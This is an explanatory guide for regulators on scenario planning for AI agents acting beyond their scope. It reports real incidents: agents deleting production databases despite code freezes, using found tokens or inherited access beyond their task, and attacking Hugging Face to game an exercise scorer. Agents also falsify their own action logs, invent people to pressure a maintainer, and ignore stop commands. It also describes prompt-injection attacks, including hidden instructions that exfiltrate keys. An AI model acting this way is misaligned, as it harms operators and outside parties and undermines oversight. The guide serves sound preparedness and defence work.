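# Scenario planning for regulators: preparing for AI agents that act beyond their intended scope

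## What regulators are planning for, and what scenario planning is

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for events that nobody can predict. Planners write specific, reasoned accounts of how things could unfold, then check whether their plans would work. Armed forces, oil companies and governments adopted it, roughly in that order, from the 1950s on. Regulators now have a new use for it, because many of the firms they oversee run AI agents that pay invoices, change customer records and write code with little human review, and these agents sometimes do things nobody at the firm intended. A regulator that has not considered this will have to decide during the event who may stop the agent and who must be told.

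### AI agents and their scope

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as payment systems, databases or web browsers. Most current products are built around a language model, which reads and produces text. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, gives it a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a plan and requests a first step, such as searching a supplier's catalogue for surgical gloves. The harness runs the search and returns the result, and the model then revises the plan if necessary and requests the next step. This process repeats until the model reports that the task is complete or the agent reaches a limit on time or spending.

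In a March 2026 foresight paper, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of four UK regulators, treats this loop as the defining feature of an agent. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* explains in its account of the paper that a system which only retrieves information is not an agent. Most agents then in use either planned a few steps and left the user to carry them out, or completed a bounded task from start to finish once someone had authorised it. The insurer Allianz, for example, has a system of seven specialised agents that processes claims for spoiled food.

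Older business software follows instructions that a programmer wrote beforehand and an auditor can read. An agent chooses its actions as it runs, so the firm has to trust its judgment as well as its execution. This point is central to the case for new security frameworks in *Agent Security RFI*, a response to a January 2026 US government request for information.

*The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, points out that an agent can have permission to use a tool without being authorised to use it in every way. Its example is a purchasing agent that may compare offers but may not place an order. Suppose a hospital's supplies office runs such an agent. The agent has to log in to each supplier's website to see the hospital's negotiated prices, and the same login lets it place orders. If it places one without authority, the supplier's system records a valid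 order from a valid customer, and quite possibly neither the hospital nor the supplier receives an alert.

An agent's scope is the set of tasks, tools, data and limits that its operator meant it to have, whether written down or implied. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent (here, the hospital), not the company that developed the underlying model. An out-of-scope action is any action the scope does not allow, whatever the cause.

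The word "implied" makes that definition hard to apply. The hospital's buyer may have typed only "find us the cheapest gloves", which doesn't make clear whether the agent may reserve stock or email a supplier to haggle. If the operator never wrote down an answer, an investigator will have little to measure the agent's conduct against. The hospital should use a login that cannot place orders where suppliers offer one, but this would settle only part of the matter, because no login setting covers haggling.

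### Control incidents and near misses

Until recently, the glove order did not clearly fit the rules on incidents. Anthropic and Microsoft both told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, that existing federal incident definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a definition that covers such an event, which they call an "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI under an executive order of 29 September; it covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports.

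In a control incident, one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to define the task or secure human oversight. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A lawyer's commentary for the National Law Review gives both definitions and contrasts control incidents with cybersecurity incidents. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source. The two can overlap, for example when an agent breaks into someone else's system. The agencies' examples of control incidents include unauthorised payments, unauthorised messages to outsiders and improper use of physical machinery.

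The hospital's glove order would count as a control incident if it were large enough, because the agent's task was limited to comparing offers and nobody told it to buy. If the supplier's site had rejected the order because the hospital had reached its credit limit, that would have been a near miss. Much depends on how "significant" is interpreted, so an authority that borrows the definition should set its own thresholds, in money or in people affected. Otherwise, firms will draw the line in different places and their reports won't be comparable.

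The Vanguard USA, citing CISA's description, reports that the definition comes with ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, particularly unreleased systems with reduced safeguards. The practices can also apply to firms that deploy agents, but a financial supervisor who holds a bank's payment agent to them would be borrowing good practices from a neighbouring field.

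### Where prompt injection fits

In the guidance, an action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. This definition excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides hostile instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a document. The attack works because language models do not separate instructions from other data, a weakness that the Center for Internet Security stresses in a report covered in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026). In one demonstration, a coding assistant read a documentation page with hidden instructions and sent access keys to an outside address that was on the product's default list of approved destinations.

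Suppose a glove supplier's page contains invisible text instructing visiting agents to order ten thousand boxes, and the hospital's agent does so. The hospital receives the same invoice as before, but under the October definition this is not a control incident, because an adversary gave the instruction. The definition also excludes incidents caused by a backdoor, a secret alteration that makes a model misbehave on a cue.

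A decent argument for keeping the cases apart is that they call for different repairs. After an injection, investigators need to find the poisoned page and warn other firms that read it. After an uninstructed action, they have reason to suspect the model, the wording of the task and every other copy of the agent with the same set-up. NIST seems to favour a similar division. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it is considering one part of its revised incident guidance for cyber incidents and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

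The argument fails for planning purposes because the cause may not be known early enough. In the first hours the hospital has an order it did not want, a login and a log of actions, and it may take days to learn whether hidden text played a part. A specialist at the identity-security company BeyondTrust, in a sponsored article summarised by Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, objects that the exclusion is hard to apply because the agent's intent is usually unknown when the incident happens. BeyondTrust sells identity controls and has an interest in saying so, but the findings of a May 2026 NIST workshop, which had more than 400 participants from many sectors, are consistent with its claim. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that conventional monitoring may miss a prompt injection altogether, and that investigators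 may be unable to reproduce what happened because an AI system can respond differently under similar conditions. Officials at Japan AISI, that country's AI safety institute, add that responders who cannot observe why a system acted may misjudge how far the damage extends and then suspend far more than they need to.

A security executive goes further in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, calling the exclusion a blind spot and complaining that the guidance does not address the outside parties agents affect. The second complaint matters more to a regulator, because those parties are often the firms and consumers it is responsible for.

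A planner should cover out-of-scope actions whatever their cause, and let participants discover the cause during the exercise, as they would in a real incident. Six cyber agencies from five countries gave compatible advice in May 2026. In a passage quoted by the company newsletter TinyFish, they told organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

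### Scenario planning and its neighbours

A scenario is a specific, reasoned account of how events could unfold. Planners use it to test plans, not as a forecast. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a short version of the method for the US federal government. They name a threat, describe a plausible situation in which it occurs, work out how the government could detect it and how it could prevent or respond to it, and list the gaps. Their threats, such as an AI system escaping human control, are far larger than a glove order, but the procedure is the same at any size. They want scenarios to be plausible, but note that reality will never match them exactly.

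People often use "scenario planning", "stress test" and "exercise" interchangeably, and an authority that does so can easily commission the wrong one.

| Method | Question it answers | For the hospital's purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario planning | How could this go wrong, and what would we need in place? | The agent starts ordering on a Friday night. Who finds out, and from what? |
| Forecasting | How likely is it, and by when? | What share of hospitals will have had such an order by the end of next year? |
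| Stress testing | How much strain can the organisation take? | How much money is gone before some limit stops the orders? |
| Tabletop exercise | Do people know what they would decide, and do their decisions fit together? | Does the head of supplies think she may switch the agent off, and does the IT department agree? |
| Live simulation | Do people and systems do it in practice? | In a test copy of the system, how many more orders go out after she presses the switch? |

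Unlike the other methods, forecasting needs a record of past cases, and the record for agents is poor. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute saw unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs, with internet access deliberately left open and some safeguards switched off, according to Eurasia Review. One AI laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, according to Lebanon24. A hospital can't use either figure to work out how often its own agent will go wrong. A scenario can still be worth rehearsing when nobody can estimate its probability.

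A stress test, a method used in bank supervision, calculates how much damage a scenario could do. If the hospital's login allows orders of up to £500 with no daily cap, and the agent can place one every 20 seconds, it can place 180 orders and spend up to £90,000 in an hour. That is the potential cost of an hour's delay in stopping the agent, and MeriTalk reports that participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may outpace human responders.

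A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which the people who would respond to an event talk through their decisions as a scenario unfolds. It is inexpensive and can be short. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system. CISA's first exercise on AI incidents took four hours and simulated a cyberattack on an AI-enabled system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. Because participants only describe what they would do, someone can say "I would switch it off" without discovering that the switch does not work. A live simulation exposes such failures, but it costs much more and carries some risk of causing the disruption it rehearses.

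### Where the method came from

In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, wrote step-by-step accounts of how a nuclear war might unfold. He took the word "scenario" from the film business. There was no series of past nuclear wars from which to calculate odds, so a careful story was the best tool available. Royal Dutch Shell brought the technique into business. In the early 1970s Pierre Wack and his fellow planners at Shell presented managers with scenarios in which oil-producing states held back supply and prices jumped. When the Arab oil embargo began in October 1973, the managers had at least discussed something similar. Admirers credit the scenarios with much of Shell's later success, but this is hard to check because nobody knows how the company would have done without them.

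Governments were next to adopt scenario planning. The United Kingdom started its Foresight programme in 1994, and Singapore opened a Scenario Planning Office under its prime minister in 1995. The DRCF's paper on agents uses the same method. DRCF staff combined two uncertainties, how capable agents become and how widely people adopt them, to get four futures, and experts from all four regulators examined each one in a joint workshop. According to Digital Watch, the most acute near-term risk is in the future where agents are widely adopted but not very capable.

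Scenarios like these describe a whole market some years ahead, and they help an authority decide what powers and staff it will need. They are of little use on the Friday night when the orders start. To prepare for that night, planners need much smaller scenarios, each about one agent in one firm and an official who must make a decision before midnight.

### Which authorities, and what each can see

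Financial supervisors have a stake because banks, insurers and payment firms already use agents for tasks involving money. Cyber agencies such as CISA handle break-ins and the warnings that follow. Data protection and consumer bodies deal with what happens to people's information and purchases. AI offices are newer, and their powers vary. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models, while the US centre that helped write the October guidance works through evaluations and voluntary agreements with developers, as it explains on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page.

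No single regulator sees a whole event. The DRCF gives the example of a large retailer that deploys an autonomous customer assistant. The data protection regulator has an interest if the assistant makes automated decisions about credit or loyalty discounts, and the financial regulator has an interest if it arranges financial products. The communications regulator may have to treat the assistant as a search service if it gathers information from other websites, and the competition authority will want to know whether it steers customers away from rivals.

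If the assistant grants credit over a weekend to several hundred people it should have refused, the financial regulator may hear first, from the retailer or from complaints. The data protection regulator may hear weeks later, when a customer asks how the assistant made the decision. The cyber agency hears nothing, because nobody broke in. The developer of the underlying model may know of the same fault at two other retailers but have no duty to tell any of these bodies.

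Digital Watch reports that the DRCF's members will not accept "my agent did it" as a defence, however autonomous the agent. Gathering evidence is harder than assigning legal responsibility, because the model's developer, the company that built the system and the firm that deployed it each hold part of the evidence. Countries with a single lead authority for AI have the same problem at the limits of that authority's remit. An exercise with only one regulator will therefore tend to test the part of the event that the regulator would have seen anyway.

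### The order of the work

An authority cannot rehearse every failure, so it first chooses which ones to plan for, and past incidents and near misses are the best guide. It then writes the chosen failures up as scenarios, with enough detail about the agent, its permissions and the firm's controls that participants cannot dismiss a difficulty. Next it picks a format and runs the exercise. The exercise has to test whether anyone would notice the agent's action and how soon, whether anyone would have the means and authority to stop it, and whether the right people would get a report and normal service would resume. It has to test these separately, because a firm can pass one and fail another. Finally, each fault needs an owner and a deadline for the repair, and the authority should run the scenario again once the owner reports the fault fixed.

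## Choosing which failures to plan for

Planners start their list of failures with real events, leaving out cases in which an operator set out to do harm and the agent obeyed. For each event, they record the date, what the operator asked the agent to do, which boundary the agent crossed, what happened as a result, and whether anyone suffered harm or a researcher only showed that harm was possible. They then group the events by effect, because the effect is known before the cause.

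*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) sorts 695 incidents into 12 failure modes by how the interaction between user and agent broke down. In some, for example, the user could not see what the agent was doing, or saw it but could not stop it. This grouping helps people who design agents, but a supervisor can manage with five types, each tied to a loss that firms already understand: unintended transactions, destructive changes to data or systems, runaway tool use (loops that consume money or capacity), action against outside parties, and interference with monitoring or shutdown.

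### Purchases and transfers made in error

In February 2025 a journalist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs near his home. According to Wang and colleagues, Operator bought a dozen through the delivery service Instacart and charged about $31 to his card. He had only asked it to find eggs, so this is the same kind of failure as the hospital's glove order, on a smaller scale.

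Some reported incidents involve larger sums but have weaker evidence behind them. AgentRisk, a small database meant for agents to consult, lists an agent that sent $250,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet when it should have sent $4. The agent was authorized to make the payment but got the amount wrong, so a check on whether it could pay at all would have missed the error. Planners should treat the entry as a lead to verify, but requiring a person to confirm payments above a set limit is sound even if the entry proves wrong.

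Some transaction failures happen slowly. Over three weeks, customers persuaded an agent running a vending business to give away goods and cut prices to zero, until the business went broke. No single sale would have looked alarming to a supervisor. In another of the cases that Wang and colleagues collected, an attacker reached a trading agent's dashboard and got the agent to move about $106,200 in cryptocurrency. Nobody saw the queued instructions until the money was gone. That case belongs on the list even though the October US definition would exclude it.

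### Databases deleted by coding agents

In the best-known destructive case, from July 2025, a company founder was building software with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted the production database, the live one that a business runs on, even though the founder had imposed an explicit freeze and repeatedly told it to change nothing.

In February 2026, a coding agent deleted DataTalks.Club's production database and its automatic backups while moving the organisation's systems to new infrastructure. The agent was working from an out-of-date record of those systems. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) reports that the organisation got its data back a day later from a copy that the cloud provider's support staff held internally.

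Two months later it happened to PocketOS, a Utah company that makes software for car-rental firms. *9 seconds*, mhsu2112's prototype accident report drawn from public sources, dates the event to Friday 24 April 2026. The agent was working on a test copy of the system when its login failed. It found another access token in an unrelated file, with far wider permissions than the job needed, and used it to delete the storage volume that held both the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). That entry, an AI-generated summary of news coverage, also lists significant data loss, but *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* reports that the hosting provider recovered the data from its own backups and then changed its service to delay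 deletions. Anyone who builds a scenario from a news summary should check for later accounts of the event.

At both DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data survived in a copy the agent couldn't reach. A scenario writer shouldn't assume such a copy exists, because many firms have never asked their hosting provider whether it keeps one.

An agent can also harm people who have never dealt with it. In 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the rule that two people must approve a change to live systems. It took one of Amazon's cloud services offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

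In these cases, something stopped working and people noticed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reports of damage to files and found that agents overwrote data (44%) slightly more often than they deleted it (39%); leaked secrets made up the remaining 17%. An overwritten file keeps its name but has the wrong contents. According to the study, neither users nor agents can reliably recognise such effects. An authority should therefore plan for at least one case of corruption that is hard to notice, such as an agent filling in missing customer addresses with invented ones, as well as an obvious deletion.

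### The breach of Hugging Face

The fullest evidence of AI agents acting against outside parties comes from tests that AI developers and evaluators ran in 2026. The largest event involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started a set of cybersecurity exercises with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone on its own exercise. An unintended fault made many of the exercises impossible to solve. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the agents contacted one another, and that by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. Their apparent purpose was to learn how the exercise's automatic scorer worked so that they could pass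 without solving the task. Transcripts show agents joining the attack after recognising that it was outside their assignment.

METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises. They had over a thousand very long transcripts to review, and delegated much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says it lost nothing important to redaction except where noted in its report. The counts are therefore good approximations, and planners who cite "about 700" in a briefing should keep the word "about".

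The same event is also the best-documented case of runaway tool use. The agents had access to an internal store of software packages so that they could install what they needed. They used it tens of thousands of times as a message board, which OpenAI had not intended. METR gives no cost for that traffic, but it estimates that its own analysis used around $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free.

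Few ordinary runaway bills become public, probably because the firm that pays is the only victim and has no reason to announce it. Planners may have to construct this scenario from their own calculations or from older cases of trading losses caused by faulty software. Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent uses a price-lookup service that charges 40p a query, and a formatting error makes it repeat one query every two seconds. It spends £720 an hour. If the loop starts at six on Friday evening and nobody checks until six on Monday morning, the bill is £43,200, even though the agent had permission for everything it did.

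### Anthropic's disclosures and the British tests

At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during security evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The models had been instructed to attack targets in an exercise. Anthropic had told them that they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner led to the test machines being connected to the live internet, according to a security executive's TechRadar article about victims. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 outside systems, including one at a security vendor. The TechRadar article lists Australia's Medicare portal and US State Department forms among the affected outsiders.

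On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI had assigned its agents a challenge inside a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* identifies 19 occasions, across 10 of 122 runs, on which an agent went beyond the test and acted on the real internet. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm, though it says that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on human vigilance.

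Deployed agents have acted against outsiders too, on a smaller scale. After a volunteer maintainer rejected a code contribution because an AI agent had written it, the agent looked him up and published a post accusing him of discrimination. ITWeb reports that OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to external platforms. A data protection authority may want to list such uploads as a separate type of failure.

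### Why 10 in 122 is not a failure rate

Ten in 122 is about 8%, but that rate can't be applied to agents in banks and hospitals, because AISI ran its tests with the internet open and safeguards off. The institute chose these conditions to measure the most the models could do, and says that these configurations are not commercially available. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the permitted area.

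The 8% average also combines very different rates for individual models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs combined.

AISI's 122 trials were also not independent. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used the public messages and accounts it left behind. AISI's rate is also about 1,900 times the laboratory rate mentioned earlier, six incidents in 141,006 evaluations. A gap that wide suggests that the test set-up and how hard people looked for incidents affect the rate at least as much as the agents' tendency to exceed their scope.

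To calculate a failure rate for payment agents, an authority would need to know how many tasks they had completed under normal permissions and how many of those exceeded their scope, including any that nobody noticed. Public records do not contain those totals. Rehearsal would still be necessary if the rate were low, because an agent that exceeded its scope once in 100,000 tasks would do so every two days on average at a firm that gave it 50,000 tasks a day.

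### Interference with monitoring or shutdown

In 2026 a safety director at Meta told an agent built on OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, to wait for her approval before acting on her email. The agent began deleting messages in bulk and continued despite repeated commands to stop. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports her explanation that the agent had summarised its conversation history to save space, and the summary had left out her instruction.

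Nothing in that account suggests that the agent resisted her. The stop command simply failed, which is enough to ruin a firm's plan that depends on one. Active interference is rarer. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, many from tests, in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them the agent overreached and was also somewhat deceptive, and in five its steps could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

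That reassurance looks weaker after July. METR's investigators found that agents in the Hugging Face event had tried to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked, some of these attempts had worked, always on a small scale. In the British tests, after a member of the public challenged an agent's code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Planners should include one scenario in which the agent's log is wrong. The participants would then need a record that the agent cannot alter, such as the supplier's order system or the bank's payment log.

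### What incident databases hold and miss

The general databases mostly record other kinds of events. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports, recorded 346 incidents for 2025, of which 179 involved faked voices, images or video, according to Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026). The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview* classes only 2% of that database's incidents as occurring before deployment, so the database contains few events like AISI's.

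Specialised collections are closer to what a planner needs. By October 2026, the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022, according to ITWeb. They include unauthorised deletions of files and databases, cyber intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. Of the five types, only runaway tool use is missing, and its absence fits the suspicion that firms don't disclose the resulting bills.

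Some other incident counts are much larger than thirty. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger of 59 incidents kept by Manifold Security. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026) reports that the Orca AI Incident Archive held 354 records in September 2026, but 70 of them concern policy, 85 are research, and only 127 involve confirmed harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) started with 602 candidates and kept 487 after merging 115 duplicates. Many of the 487 are software weaknesses reported before anyone exploited them, and real harm occurred in 184.

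Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as one record. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026), describes a general pattern rather than a particular event. Globaia's *Already Happening* reports over 5,000 entries in the AI Incident Database, while Wang and colleagues counted 1,505 in June 2026. The larger figure may be a count of news reports, since the database files several reports under one incident.

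Even people counting only the laboratories' own disclosures reach different totals. The security executive in TechRadar counted roughly 30 published accounts from four companies between July and October 2026 and put the true total at over 80. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that developers and researchers are examining tens of thousands of episodes, most of them undisclosed. Some of those are ordinary internal tests, so the number is a poor measure of harm.

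No single incident database is complete. Wang and colleagues took the incidents with "agent" in the title from the AI Incident Database and a second public repository. They found 30 distinct events, and only six appeared in both. A planner should search at least two databases and merge the duplicates by hand.

The more serious gap is the lack of detail in the records. Kumar and colleagues could not analyse reversibility, financial loss or the agent's level of authority because too few sources mention them, and for 390 of their 487 records they could not establish from the sources whether any safeguard worked. Only 24% of the incidents in Manifold's ledger had a full account of the root cause. Both groups have a commercial interest in the subject (Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their employer sells security products for agents), but neither gains much from admitting that its records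 are incomplete.

Their registry does support one firm conclusion, that good results on attack tests don't prove an agent is ready. It contains 92 failures that no attacker triggered, and 87 of those did real harm. InjecAgent, a widely known set of 1,054 security tests for agents, contains no such case, because every test starts with an attacker's hidden instruction. A firm that offers good results on tests of that sort has shown how its agent copes with attackers, but not what it does when something routine goes wrong, such as a failed login.

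An authority can use databases to identify which kinds of failure to consider, but not to determine how common each one is. It has to get the missing detail by asking the firms it supervises to report their own incidents and near misses, since only the firm that runs an agent can see in full what the agent did to its systems.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

News coverage often calls these agents "rogue", as in Scientific American's report on the British tests, *AI agents went rogue again*. Bernard Montel, a technology executive at the security company Tenable, argues in TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026) that the word does harm because it presents an engineering fault as a rebellion for which no one is responsible. He says an agent pursues the objective people gave it, but by a route they failed to anticipate. He would hold the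 developer responsible for the model's basic behaviour and the business that deploys it responsible for the access it gives the agent.

The deployed cases give him a good deal of support. PocketOS's agent found a token with excessive permissions, Kiro inherited an engineer's access, and Anthropic's test machines should not have been on the live internet. In each case, a stricter configuration would have prevented or limited the harm.

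Others think configuration explains only part of these incidents. Researchers told Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents grow more capable. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the attack's investigators calls it a major warning shot. AISI's account is the most useful here because the institute had good reason to blame its own set-up, and did so at length, but found that the set-up did not fully explain what happened. In some runs the agent behaved the same way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. METR wants independent inquiries to establish whether particular rounds of training reinforced such behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

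The two explanations are compatible. A login with broad permissions lets a bad choice cause a large loss, but it does not explain why Replit's agent kept acting during a code freeze. The explanations lead to different scenarios, and a regulator that has not noticed which one it assumes will write only the scenarios that follow from it.

If the cause is a configuration error, participants in the hospital's scenario can find it. The purchasing agent's login allowed orders of up to £500 with no daily cap. The IT department discovers this by mid-evening and changes the setting, and the orders stop. This exercise tests whether the hospital knows what its agents can access and who may change that access. The regulator can follow up fairly easily by asking other hospitals to check the same setting.

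In the scenario where the model's behaviour is to blame, the agent's login was set up correctly and could not place orders. The agent was still trying to secure the cheapest gloves, so it emailed the supplier's sales desk in the buyer's name and agreed a contract. No setting is clearly at fault, and nobody can say what the agent would try next if the hospital blocked its email. Forty other hospitals run agents on the same model. The regulator has to decide from one case whether to ask all of them to suspend their agents, and the developer holds most of the information the regulator would want before deciding.

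An authority should write the configuration version first, because evidence from deployed agents supports it best and firms can act on the results. It should then write a second version in which the obvious repair fails. Both versions should describe what the agent did and avoid the word "rogue", because participants who read it will decide on a cause before the exercise begins.

### Ranking the failures

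A first pass through the record will produce more possible failures than any authority can rehearse. Nobody can estimate how likely each one is, so regulators have to rank them by how bad they would be and how hard they would be to catch. Four criteria cover this, and a three-point scale is precise enough given the quality of the evidence.

| Criterion | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: who bears the harm | The operator alone | The operator's customers or suppliers | People or firms with no link to the operator |
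| Speed: time from the first wrong action to serious harm | Days | Hours | Minutes or less |
| Reversibility: who can undo it | The operator, unaided | Only someone else, or only in part | Nobody |
| Detectability: how the operator finds out | An obvious failure or an immediate alarm | A later check | An outsider's complaint, or not at all |

METR offers a precedent for scoring detectability. It grades each of its 44 cases by the level of oversight that would have been needed to catch or stop the agent, from a routine check to an active human investigation. That level is easier to judge than how sinister the agent's behaviour seems.

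The scores below apply the scale to one event of each type. They are judgments based on published facts, except in the case of the hospital's loop, which is invented.

| Event | Reach | Speed | Reversibility | Detectability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator buys eggs | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| PocketOS database deleted | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Hospital agent repeats a paid query all weekend | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
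| Agent in the AISI tests tries to insert malicious code | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Agents at OpenAI falsify their own records | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

The totals are a poor guide to which failures to plan for. They put a $31 grocery order only one point below an attack on a public software project, because adding the columns lets a high score for speed make up for a low one for reach. An authority should ignore the total and give priority to any failure that scores 3 for reach or reversibility, because the operator cannot repair that kind of harm by itself. The authority can then use the speed and detectability scores to decide what the exercise should test. If speed scores 3, the agent will act too fast for anyone to stop it by hand, so the exercise should concentrate on automatic limits and on restoring what was lost. If detectability scores 3, the organisers should begin without telling participants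 that anything is wrong.

The scores should describe the failure as it would happen at a supervised firm, where it may be worse than in the original incident. PocketOS gets a 2 for reversibility because its hosting provider had kept backups. At a firm whose provider keeps none, the same deletion would get a 3 and move to the top of the firm's list. Two people should score separately and compare afterwards. Kumar and colleagues had a second reviewer check every record in their registry, but they could not claim independent agreement because that reviewer could see the first set of labels.

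Before scoring failures, the authority asks its firms what their agents have permission to do, and sets aside any failure that none of those agents could cause. The answers need some scepticism because they may be incomplete. PocketOS, for example, would probably not have listed a token that was in an unrelated file.

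## Writing the scenarios

"Purchasing agent places orders it should not" is a useful entry on a ranked list, but it gives participants in an exercise nothing to decide. To turn it into a scenario, the writer has to specify nine details, which the table lists for the hospital's agent.

| Field | What the writer settles | The hospital's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and mandate | The task as the operator worded it, gaps included | "Find us the cheapest gloves." A staff policy forbids the agent to buy, but nobody put that in its instructions. |
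| Authority it holds | Everything its logins and tools let it do | Its supplier login accepts orders of up to £500 each, with no daily cap. |
| Trigger | The event that starts the failure | At 6 p.m. on Friday the supplier announces that prices will rise at midnight. |
| Boundary crossed | The limit, and where it is written, if anywhere | The agent starts buying a year's supply, worth £60,000. |
| Speed | The rate, and the time until the agent finishes | One order every 20 seconds, so 120 orders in 40 minutes. |
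| Dependent systems | Whatever acts on the agent's output | The stock system sees gloves on the way and cancels a standing order with another supplier. |
| First visible sign | Who sees what, and when | At 6.20 p.m. the supplier's credit desk emails a shared mailbox. The agent has spent £30,000. |
| Facts withheld | What is true but participants must find out | The login can place orders. The supplier will cancel them free until 6 a.m. on Saturday. |
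| Decisions forced | Who must choose what, and by when | The supplies manager: suspend the agent now, or wait for IT? The regulator: warn other hospitals tonight? |

The writer should start with the bottom row, because participants who have no decision to make are only being briefed. The other rows depend on that decision. If the authority wants to learn who may stop the agent, the first sign has to arrive while the agent is still buying. An email at 6.45 p.m. would arrive after the last order, so the exercise would instead test how well the hospital cancels orders.

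The authority row should list all the agent's powers, including those the task doesn't need. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, advise planners to consider every action that a tool or login could enable, and the harm each could do (*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, 2025). The hospital's login may also let the agent change the delivery address. This scenario doesn't use that power, but a participant may well ask about it.

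Triggers should be ordinary events, like the failed login that started the PocketOS deletion, because participants can dismiss an exotic one as something that would never happen to them. The dependent systems are there so that the obvious repair creates a new problem. For example, if the hospital cancels all the agent's orders, it also loses the standing order for gloves and runs short. Participants can only guess at a withheld fact if nothing in the scenario would reveal it, so each one needs a piece of evidence that they could find by asking, such as the IT department's list of what each login can do.

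Two of the filters that Stix and colleagues applied to other people's scenarios also work as checks on a draft. The text should trace how one event led to the next, and the outcome should be specific enough for someone to put a price on it. An engineer who runs the kind of agent described should look for flaws in the scenario before participants see it.

### Crossing two uncertain drivers

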